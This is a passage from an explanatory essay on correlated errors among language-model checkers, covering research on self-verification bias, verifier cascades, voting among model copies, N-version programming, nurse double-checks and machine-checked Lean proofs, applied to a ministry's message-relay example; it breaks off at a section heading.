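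The evidence from Gorbett and colleagues is also fairly strong. One of their datasets consists of short, carefully prepared statements, such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", which should have very few wrong labels. The error correlation there was still 0.28 for written answers and 0.36 for probes. Their test with opposite claims doesn't use an answer key, so a faulty key can't have produced the shared errors they found with it.

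Chen's results are more vulnerable to faulty answer keys. In a separate test, Chen kept only programming problems for which a known correct solution passed the automatic grader, and all 18 models still failed on 5 of 63. Chen reports no similar screening for the mathematics problems. If faulty keys caused 9 of the 17 joint failures, the joint failure rate would drop to about 2.5 per cent, close to the original prediction (which would also fall somewhat). A mathematician could check all 17 problems by hand.

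Some items in Kohli's data may have no right answer. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35 per cent of people had chosen the same answer as the models. But ambiguity explains only part of the overlap, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

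### Hard items

Checkers who have nothing in common can also make correlated errors, because some messages are harder to check than others. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of the errors in easy messages and 50 per cent in hard ones, and half the messages are hard. Each misses 30 per cent on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of message, 13 per cent of all errors are missed by both checkers, and the correlation between their misses is 0.19.

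These shared errors are real, unlike errors in the answer key. Whatever the reason for them, 130 wrong figures per 1,000 get past both of the ministry's checkers instead of 90. But if some messages are too hard for anyone who lacks the officer's notes, switching to a different model won't help much. A trial whose test set has too many hard messages will also exaggerate how much the checkers' errors overlap in daily work.

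Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong avoids part of this problem, since it counts only questions that both missed. It still can't distinguish a weakness the models share from a wrong answer that would tempt anyone, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Chen's co-failure rate doesn't separate shared weaknesses from shared difficulty, and Gorbett and colleagues think shared difficulty probably contributes to their results.

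Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make the strongest case that difficulty matters. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a model from educational testing that predicts each answer from the language model's ability and the item's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

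However, they had to infer difficulty from the language models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. To show this, Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, which they expected to make similar errors. When the 40 were analysed on their own, their errors seemed almost uncorrelated, because the method attributed the shared errors to difficult items. The correlation appeared when the analysis included other types of program that got some of those items right.

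Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the items can explain away any pattern of shared errors, so statistics alone can't settle whether the overlap is real. But on the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had made them than to accuracy or subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the overlap in that data is real, but they leave the question open for HELM.

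Kohli avoided the circularity by measuring each item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. If the models had been independent, their vote should have been about 94 per cent accurate, 22 points more than it was. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of that gap, or 13.5 per cent when the items were divided more finely. This is better evidence of shared weaknesses, but an item that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

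The ministry can run a similar test by adding a very different kind of checker to its trial, such as a clerk who sees exactly what the models see but doesn't use a language model. If the clerk correctly handles many of the items that all the models miss, those items weren't impossible, and the models probably share a blind spot.

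## Whether checks by copies of the same model help

The easiest way to check a language model's work is to run the same model again. Whether the second run catches an error depends on what caused it. If the model miscopied a date at random, a second run will probably get it right, but if the model always takes 03/04 to mean 4 March when the officer meant 3 April, every run will make the same mistake. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) sorts checkers by how closely they are related to the model whose work they check: the same model, another model in its family, or a model from a different family.

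### Why each further check catches less

Suppose 1,000 wrong figures reach a checker. Half are obvious errors, of which it passes 5 per cent, and half are subtle ones, of which it passes 55 per cent. It therefore lets through 25 obvious errors and 275 subtle ones, an average false-accept rate of 30 per cent. A second copy of the checker receives a much harder batch. It passes about 1 of the 25 and 151 of the 275, so it stops only about half of the errors that reach it, compared with 70 per cent for the first check.

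In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Jiangang Han develops this into a general theory. Each wrong message has its own chance α of fooling the checker on any one look. It gets past *k* checks with probability α^*k*, so

share of wrong messages that survive k checks = average of α^k

This would be 0.3^*k*, as for independent checks, if α were 0.3 for every message, but when α varies, the average is higher from the second check onwards. The messages that survive are mainly those this checker is likely to pass.

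A single number, the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong message, measures how much α varies:

ρ = variance of α / (ā(1 − ā))

where ā is the average false-accept rate. The correlation is 0 if all wrong messages have the same chance of passing, and 1 if some always pass and the rest never do. In the example, the variance is 0.25², or 0.0625, so ρ is 0.0625/0.21, or about 0.3.

Han usually lets α vary smoothly instead of taking only two values. With a *beta distribution*, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, the share of the remaining wrong messages that gets past the next check after *j* checks is

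(a + j) / (a + b + j)

where *a* = ā(1/ρ − 1) and *b* = (1 − ā)(1/ρ − 1). For a false-accept rate of 30 per cent and a correlation of 0.3, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 1.63. The first check then passes 30 per cent of wrong messages, the second 51 per cent of those left, the third 62 per cent and the tenth 86 per cent.

The table shows the results when half of the messages are initially correct, a message must pass every check, and the checker never rejects a correct one.

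| Checks | Wrong messages left, independent | Wrong messages left, ρ = 0.3 | Accepted messages that are right, independent | Accepted messages that are right, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.9% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A designer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about one in 400 accepted messages to be wrong after five checks, but the real share would be nearly one in 20. Stopping 99 per cent of wrong messages takes fifteen correlated checks, compared with four independent ones.

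Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, and the correlation of 0.3 is an example rather than a measured value. The theory also assumes that all the checks are interchangeable, which suits copies with the same instructions better than a mixed group of checkers.

### Blind spots and false alarms

The beta distribution has no true blind spots, since every error has some chance of being caught. Suppose instead that 500 of 1,000 messages are wrong, and that the checker can never catch 50 of them. Enough checks will remove the other 450, but the 50 always get through, so at best 500 of the 550 accepted messages are right, or 91 per cent. If *p* is the share of messages that are right at the start and *B* the share of errors in the blind spot, the ceiling is

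p / (p + (1 − p)B)

The formula doesn't include the catch rate for other errors, so a checker that gets better at catching them will reach the ceiling sooner without changing it.

Extra checks can make the result worse if the checker also rejects correct messages. In Han's example, half of the answers are correct before the checks. Each check accepts on average 30 per cent of wrong answers and 67 per cent of correct ones, and the chance of acceptance varies from answer to answer within both groups.

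| Checks | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 75.1% |
| 3 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

After the fifth check, further checks remove right answers faster than wrong ones. The wrong answers left by then are ones this checker nearly always accepts, but few right answers pass so reliably. The sixth check accepts about 78 per cent of the remaining wrong answers and 76 per cent of the remaining right ones. After twenty checks, only about 5 right answers and 3 wrong ones are left out of 1,000.

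According to the formula in Han's paper, producing new answers until one passes would not avoid this loss of reliability if the new answers resemble the old ones, because the share of passing answers that are wrong stays the same. Han nevertheless suggests that this approach would avoid the loss and only take longer.

### The ministry's ten relays

The earlier calculations for placing checkpoints assumed that each check had an independent 70 per cent chance of finding each error. The table recalculates some of those schedules for copies of one checker, once with a correlation of 0.3 and once with fully shared blind spots, where all copies miss the same 30 per cent of errors. As before, the checkers repair every error they find and raise no false alarms.

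| Checks | Independent | ρ = 0.3 | Wholly shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, after relay 10 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Two, after relays 5 and 10 | 90.7% | 89.2% | 86.0% |
| Two, both after relay 10 | 95.6% | 92.6% | 86.0% |
| Ten, one after every relay | 97.9% | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Ten, all after relay 10 | over 99.999% | 99.1% | 86.0% |

If the checkers share all their blind spots, every schedule that ends with a check after relay 10 leaves 86.0 per cent of reports intact, so the ministry would gain nothing from nine of its ten checks. At a correlation of 0.3, a second copy is still useful. The most disappointing result is in the last row, where about 9 reports in 1,000 are damaged instead of 3 in a million.

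An early check by a copy can help even when the copies share all their blind spots, provided that errors become harder to see further down the chain. Suppose someone turns the officer's table into prose after relay 5, and errors by the first five relays then get past the final check 60 per cent of the time instead of 30. A final check alone leaves 79.6 per cent of reports intact. Adding a check by a copy before the table becomes prose, while the errors are still easy to see, brings this back up to 86.0 per cent.

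These figures all assume a false-accept rate of 30 per cent. That rate should be measured on the relays' own errors. If the relays are copies of the checker, a rate measured on other people's errors may be too low.

### Models that accept their own errors

The most direct evidence of this comes from *Verification Mirage*, which found that models accept their own wrong answers about medical images more readily than other models' wrong answers. Six small open models each judged all the wrong answers from all six, about 20,000 in total. The researchers allowed for differences in how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were.

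Even so, all six models had higher odds of accepting an error if it was their own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. At these ratios, a model that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors would accept between 78 and 93 per cent of its own.

The researchers ran a second test, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, to see whether models simply favour answers in their own style regardless of correctness. Models were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept their own right answers than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. A general preference for their own answers therefore explains part of the effect, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers (95 per cent interval from 2 to 12). The estimates for individual models varied too much to show which of them had this extra preference.

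Even a checker that started from scratch would have missed most of these errors. When the models solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79 per cent of cases and the right answer in only about 8 per cent.

Using their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds lowered the models' accuracy slightly, from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent. Medical images are an unusually hard case, though. In a smaller comparison, the false-accept rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for them than for everyday images, so a copy that checks ordinary text may well do better.

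### The same error under another name

A model may also overlook an error because the error appears to be its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, planting identical errors either in the user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own earlier text. On one set of mathematics problems, the models corrected 88 per cent of the errors in the user's message and 18 per cent of those in their own text. Across all three sets of problems, they corrected errors in their own text 64.5 per cent less often.

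This figure compares two correction rates for planted errors, and Tsui warns that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice. Han mistakenly cites it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking.

The models could correct the same error when it came from someone else, so a lack of knowledge explains little of the failure. Adding "Wait" after the error closed 89 per cent of the gap, and models trained to reason step by step showed little or no gap. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which are mostly polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing a mistake and going back to fix it.

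A copy that receives the message in a new session sees it as somebody else's work, so it should correct more errors. But the benefit was much smaller for errors that the models had actually made. When three small models saw such errors presented as someone else's, they corrected only 4 to 11 per cent of them. A new session can get a model to question its own text, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The models in *Verification Mirage* also worked in new sessions and still favoured their own errors.

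### Eight answers to one question

Some designs draw several answers from one model and mark them all with the same program, in the hope that the program's mistakes will average out. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this on 24,998 mathematics problems, each answered eight times by a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The marking program's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group of eight, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

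The correlation varied widely with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percentage signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A program that can't recognise a certain way of writing a square root will make the same mistake each time the model writes it that way.

This is only indirect evidence about checks by copies, because the checker was a fixed set of rules, not a language model. The eight answers also share the difficulty of the problem, and Xin didn't separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of their shared form. Xin also calculated the correlation from the program's verdicts and the answer key, without using the human judgements collected for part of the data. The paper doesn't make clear how this calculation distinguishes a mistaken verdict from a correct verdict on a wrong answer. If it can't, some of the 0.53 reflects that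 a model tends to get all eight attempts at a hard problem wrong.

### What a second copy can add

A second copy finds some errors that the first misses. Song had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors between them, and about half of those errors turned up in both reviews. By these figures, a single review would find roughly a third of the errors and the second would add about 10 percentage points. An independent second review of the same quality would add about 22.

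One copy and one leading model from another company together found 56.7 per cent of the planted errors. But two reviews by the other company's model did nearly as well, so that model may just have been the better reviewer. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited. Because the errors were planted, the experiment provides little evidence about the errors a model tends to make itself, which a copy is most likely to miss.

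A copy has a better chance if it does something that the first run didn't do. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four ways for this to happen with an unchanged model:

- Several attempts at the same task may disagree, which gives the checker a specific discrepancy to investigate.
- The checker starts with a finished document, so it can concentrate on one claim at a time.
- It can look up a source or redo a calculation for exactly the claim in doubt.
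- It can follow a checklist based on earlier failures, including things that every attempt left out.

*Verification Mirage* tested a procedure of this kind. After a model accepted its own answer, a fresh copy answered the same question without seeing that answer. If the two answers conflicted, the model wrote a neutral question to decide between them, such as which side of the image a shadow is on. Another copy answered the neutral question from the image alone. A last copy matched that observation to one of the two answers without knowing which was the original.

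On average, this lowered the false-accept rate from about 73 to 40 per cent. The published averages also imply that the false-reject rate rose from about 16 to 38 per cent, so a good part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, including right ones. When the procedure was used as feedback for five rounds, accuracy stayed at its starting level of 41.3 per cent, whereas it had fallen with the ordinary check.

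### A million steps without an error

Copies did far better on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The calls formed a chain of over a million relays, so a single uncorrected error could ruin everything that followed.

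If each call made an error once in 1,000 times, an unchecked chain would have practically no chance of finishing correctly. So several copies worked on each move, and the first answer to lead by three votes won. If *p* is the probability that a copy is right, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, Laplace's formula for three independent witnesses who agree also gives the probability that the winner is right:

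p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If *p* is 0.999, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole chain has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were right.

The formula works only if errors are mostly random slips, as they were here. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 moves and found no move that went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about ten moves would have gone wrong both times if the two runs had made all the same errors.

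The task was well suited to voting among copies. The prompt gave the copies everything they needed, including a simple rule for choosing the next move, so they only had to apply it. Each step was also so small that right answers matched exactly, which made the votes easy to count. With longer steps, two copies would give identical answers less often, and the computation needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the length of the step.

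The researchers also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Discarding such replies mattered mainly because confused copies tended to go wrong on the same moves.

Even so, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and one move took 18 votes. In the sample replies for that move, copies misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move. The right move still won because copies were more likely to propose it than any single wrong move.

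If the most likely answer is wrong, voting makes things worse. Suppose copies give the right answer 45 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 55 per cent. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 35 per cent of the time. With a required lead of ten votes, it wins only 12 per cent of the time. A single such move among a million would probably have spoiled the whole run.

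The ministry could use this method for copying figures out of a report, where the steps are small and there is one right answer. It is much less suitable for deciding which of the officer's remarks to keep in a summary. If a figure has already changed from 340 to 430 before it reaches the copies, they will all give 430.

### Telling slips from blind spots

The ministry can find out which kind of error it has by repeating the check on messages it knows are wrong, much as it would test whether two different checkers err independently. The theory predicts the following results for a checker with a false-accept rate of 30 per cent.

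| | Random slips | ρ = 0.3 | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong messages accepted both times | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| Second-round pass rate if accepted the first time | 30% | 51% | 100% |
| Second-round pass rate if refused the first time | 30% | 21% | 0% |

The formula for the errors that two checkers share, rearranged, gives the correlation from the first row. If *m*₁ is the share accepted in a single round and *m*₂ the share accepted in both, then

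ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

Two rounds are enough to estimate the correlation, but the trial needs a fair number of messages. With 200 wrong messages and an estimate of 0.3, the true correlation could be from about 0.15 to 0.45.

The test messages should contain errors that the relays themselves have made, as Han stresses. Planted errors, or errors by another model, could make a copy look more independent than it is. The test should also use the same temperature as the finished chain. At temperatures near zero, a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, so even a random mistake will look like a blind spot. That result is still a useful warning, because repeating the check at that temperature would not help.

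Measuring the ceiling takes far more rounds. Han simulated a checker that always accepts a tenth of the errors and another that accepts the same tenth 97 per cent of the time. With enough checks, the second one's results would become perfect, while the first one's would stay at 91 per cent. The two were almost impossible to tell apart after five rounds, and the difference became clear only after fifty. A ministry that can run only two or three checks doesn't need to know which kind of checker it has, since an error with a 97 per cent chance of passing each check will pass all three 91 per cent of the time.

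Testing the prediction itself is more useful. If two rounds give a correlation of 0.3, about 10 of 200 wrong messages should get through five checks, whereas at most one would get through five independent checks. The ministry can run three more rounds and count the errors that remain. Someone should then read the messages that were missed, because they may share a feature, such as an ambiguous date like 03/04, that a simple rule could catch.

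## Making a check more independent

Repeating a check catches random slips. To catch a message that the checker misjudges every time, the ministry needs another checker who makes mistakes on different messages. That checker may be the better choice even if they make more errors overall.

### Accuracy against independence

Suppose the ministry's first reader accepts 10 per cent of false claims, and the ministry can add either a colleague or an outsider as a second reader. The colleague accepts only 5 per cent of false claims but learned the job from the first reader, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The outsider accepts 12 per cent and errs independently. By the formula for shared acceptance, the first reader and the colleague both accept

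0.10 × 0.05 + 0.5 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.038

or 3.8 per cent of false claims. With the outsider, the share is 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2 per cent.

Of 1,000 false claims, 100 get past the first reader. The colleague passes 38 of those 100 and the outsider passes 12. The colleague's average pass rate of 5 per cent understates the colleague's error rate on these 100 claims, because it also covers the 900 that the first reader has already stopped.

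An independent reader could accept 38 per cent of false claims and still match the colleague. If *p*₁ is the first reader's false-accept rate, *p*₂ the colleague's and *ρ* their correlation, this break-even rate is

p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − p₁)/p₁)

| Colleague's correlation with the first reader | False claims both accept | Break-even rate for an independent reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
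| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 38% |

If the correlation were 0.1, the colleague would be very slightly better than the outsider, so the ministry should measure the correlation before it gives up any accuracy for independence. It should also compare how many true claims each reader would reject, because replacing the second reader with a coin toss would let only 5 per cent of false claims past both checks but reject half of the true ones.

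Switching to another model family is an easy way to seek independence, but the benefit can be lost if the new model accepts more false claims. With the colleague's error rates, the drop in correlation that Gorbett et al. found, from 0.36 to 0.26, would lower the share of false claims that both checks accept from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent. That gain would disappear if the new model accepted 8 per cent of false claims instead of 5.

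### Going back to the source

A checker who phones the village head doesn't depend on the relayed message. Suppose the checker gets through for two-thirds of the claims, learns the truth each time, and passes the remaining third unchecked. Then 3.3 per cent of false claims get past both the first reader and the checker, slightly fewer than the 3.8 per cent that get past the first reader and the colleague.

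This assumes that the village head is as easy to reach about a false claim as about a true one. If bad phone lines also garbled the original reports, the unchecked third will contain more than a third of the errors. The village head may also have supplied the officer's count, in which case he would only repeat his mistake when called. To catch that, someone has to count the households again.

Calls and visits take time, so the ministry may have to save them for the claims that would do the most damage if false.

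### Hiding the first answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an *independent* double-check, each nurse verifies the drug and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a *primed* one, the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

In 2016, observers followed nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney whose policy required independent checks for most medicines. Of 3,563 doses that needed one, nurses checked only 36 independently. Another 3,296 doses got a primed check, and the other 231 got an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. There was still no clear benefit after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. The checks took about 133 hours of the second nurses'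 time a day.

Those figures apply to primed checks, since nurses did hardly any independent ones. A simulation with 82 nurses, published in 2026, tested independent checks with planted errors. Nurses found 66 per cent of the errors when they checked alone and 78 per cent when two checked independently. Two nurses would have found about 89 per cent if each had been as careful as when working alone and the errors one missed had been unrelated to those the other missed.

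Only experienced nurses benefited, with their detection rate rising from 63 per cent alone to 82.5 per cent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73 per cent of errors alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. They also found about a quarter more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, perhaps because they relied on the second. In the formula for shared acceptance, the first reader's error rate is fixed, but adding a checker can change it. If the ministry's first reader relaxed and accepted 20 per cent of false claims, the share that also got past the outsider would double to 2.4 per cent.

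An earlier trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018), also favoured double-checks. In it, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked noticed a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who used single checks, so most pairs missed it with either method.

The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found too little evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. It identified only three good studies, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). One found that double-checks were significantly associated with fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices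 agreed that good studies are scarce but still recommended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. That seems reasonable for a few high-risk drugs, but the case for checking nearly every dose is weaker, given the resources it takes.

Hiding the first answer from the checker takes the ministry little effort. A checker can write down the number of households from the officer's note before seeing the relayed figure of 430. If the checker is a language model, the ministry can leave the first model's answer out of the prompt. However, the blind procedure in *Verification Mirage* led models to reject many more right answers as well as wrong ones, so the ministry should count both kinds of rejection.

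### Separate people, shared failures

Hiding the answer prevents one checker from copying another's error, but two people can still make the same error separately. The classic example is Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, nine written by students in Virginia and 18 by students in California. Six never failed in a million tests, and the average program failed on about 700.

One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests. One of the California programs failed on 936, and these included all 323. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. As a checker of the Virginia program, the California program would have been right on 99.9 per cent of all tests but wrong on every test where the other failed. (Their wrong outputs may have differed, so comparing them might still have raised an alarm.)

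Experience didn't prevent shared errors. The student with the most experience of real-time programming wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs. Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

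Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require any contact between programmers: some inputs are hard for everyone. The arithmetic is the same as in Han's theory of repeated checks, with many programmers in place of many runs of one checker. If *θ* is the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input, the share of inputs on which two programs both fail is

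average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the share under independence, and the variance is the extra that comes from differences in difficulty.

According to the experiment's published counts, two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 tests in a million, compared with fewer than one if failures were independent. In a majority vote among three programs, at least two would have failed on about 37 tests in a million on average, compared with about one under independence. But a single program failed on about 700, so separate programming still helped a great deal. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

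It is also hard to prove that very reliable checkers fail independently. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 tests, and their failures were independent, the ministry would need a billion tests to expect ten joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

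Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most purposes. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, points out that language models have made it much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with it again. But the lower cost does not necessarily make the versions more independent.

### A different method or notation

Eckhardt and Lee's equation assumes that all the programmers find the same inputs hard, but checkers who use different methods may find different inputs hard. In the earlier example, two checkers each missed 10 per cent of the errors in easy messages and 50 per cent in hard ones, and 13 per cent of all errors got past both. Suppose the easy messages are tables and the hard ones are prose, and we replace one checker with someone who misses 50 per cent of the errors in tables and 10 per cent in prose. Each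 checker still misses 30 per cent on average, but only 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, of errors get past both. This is less than the 9 per cent for independent checkers because the new pair's errors are negatively correlated.

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a similar effect from a single language model by making it express the same idea in two notations. The model had to turn an English description of a programming task into a *specification*, a logical statement of which outputs are right for each input. One task was to find the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or to return −1 if there is no such number. Of the 30 specifications the model wrote, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a number existed, and only five were right, so a vote selected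 the wrong specification.

The researchers cut ten of the model's attempts at a task into fragments and built two small artificial languages from the fragments. Both languages can express all ten attempts, but each attempt has a different structure in each language, so the model can't translate between them by swapping words. The model then wrote ten specifications in each language, and the researchers accepted a specification only if a logic solver proved it equivalent to one in the other language.

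They also measured how often two wrong specifications contained the same error. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this happened in 10.07 per cent of pairs written in one ordinary notation and 5.72 per cent of pairs written in the two artificial languages. On HumanEval+, a set of mostly easier tasks, the share fell only from 25.23 to 21.88 per cent.

The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as a vote and left most tasks without an answer. It accepted a specification for 30 per cent of HumanEval+ tasks and 9 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73 and 49 per cent. But the initial attempts contained a correct specification for only 39 and 13 per cent of tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. A ministry that can send a question back to the officer is better off getting no answer than a wrong one.

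Agreement between the two languages was still far from proof that a specification was right. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, about half of the accepted specifications passed every test, compared with roughly a quarter under voting. Both languages came from the same ten attempts, so they could share errors. Their structure also mattered, as the share of accepted specifications that were right fell by 15 per cent when the researchers built each language from a different half of the attempts and no longer required the structures to differ.

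Disagreement between the languages could reveal an ambiguous task. One task was to check whether any rotation of a second word appears in a first word, but its description didn't cover the case where the second word is empty. Eight of the ten specifications in one language required the answer "no" in that case, while all ten in the other required "yes". Repeating the question in either language alone would have given a confident answer, although only the task's author could decide which answer was correct.

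The ministry could check the ambiguous date 03/04 by asking two models different questions. One model could give the month, while the other works out how many days have passed since the officer's previous report. If that report was dated 28 March, a model that reads 03/04 as 4 March will get a negative number, which should raise an alarm.

### Running the code

When the message is a computer program, a checker can run it instead of relying on someone's opinion of it. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a faulty program for the list task never checks whether the second number is smaller than the first. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 it returns −1, although 0 is smaller than 6. A reviewer could easily overlook the wrong limit in the code, but anyone who runs the program on that list and knows the right answer will see the error.

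But the checker has to think of such a list, and random tests can miss rare faults. Each program in Knight and Leveson's study had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment. One programmer had forgotten to set the result of a calculation in certain cases, and this fault caused 607 failures in the million tests that followed. At that rate, a program with no other fault would pass 200 random tests about 89 per cent of the time.

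Knight and Leveson gave each version of the program a different set of 200 tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a trade-off in testing, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If every version passes the same tests, any remaining faults are ones those tests can't reveal.

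### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the language model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called the *kernel* checks every step against fixed logical rules. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

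They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was right. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts had already examined it.
- The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same file.
- The code proved the intended statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof was valid. Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

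Using several checkers matters because a kernel is a program and can contain faults. Lean's kernel had such a fault, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena. Two of the checkers for the Riemann proof have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is sound.

The mathematicians Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also published detailed checks. Both ran them with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models used to discover the proof. Using related models would be a weakness if Claude had only read the proof and given an opinion, but its job was to run the checkers, which anyone can rerun without Claude. Rubinstein published the scripts for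 doing so.

Formal proofs have become much easier to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. Checking that proof still took a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes running out of memory and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

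A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because its proof may pass every check.

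Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that the proof "is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Someone therefore has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most complicated definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in Mathlib.

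The ministry could formally prove that its delivery schedule gives every village enough water if the household counts are right, but no proof can show that the officer's count of 340 households is correct.

### When a check becomes a formality

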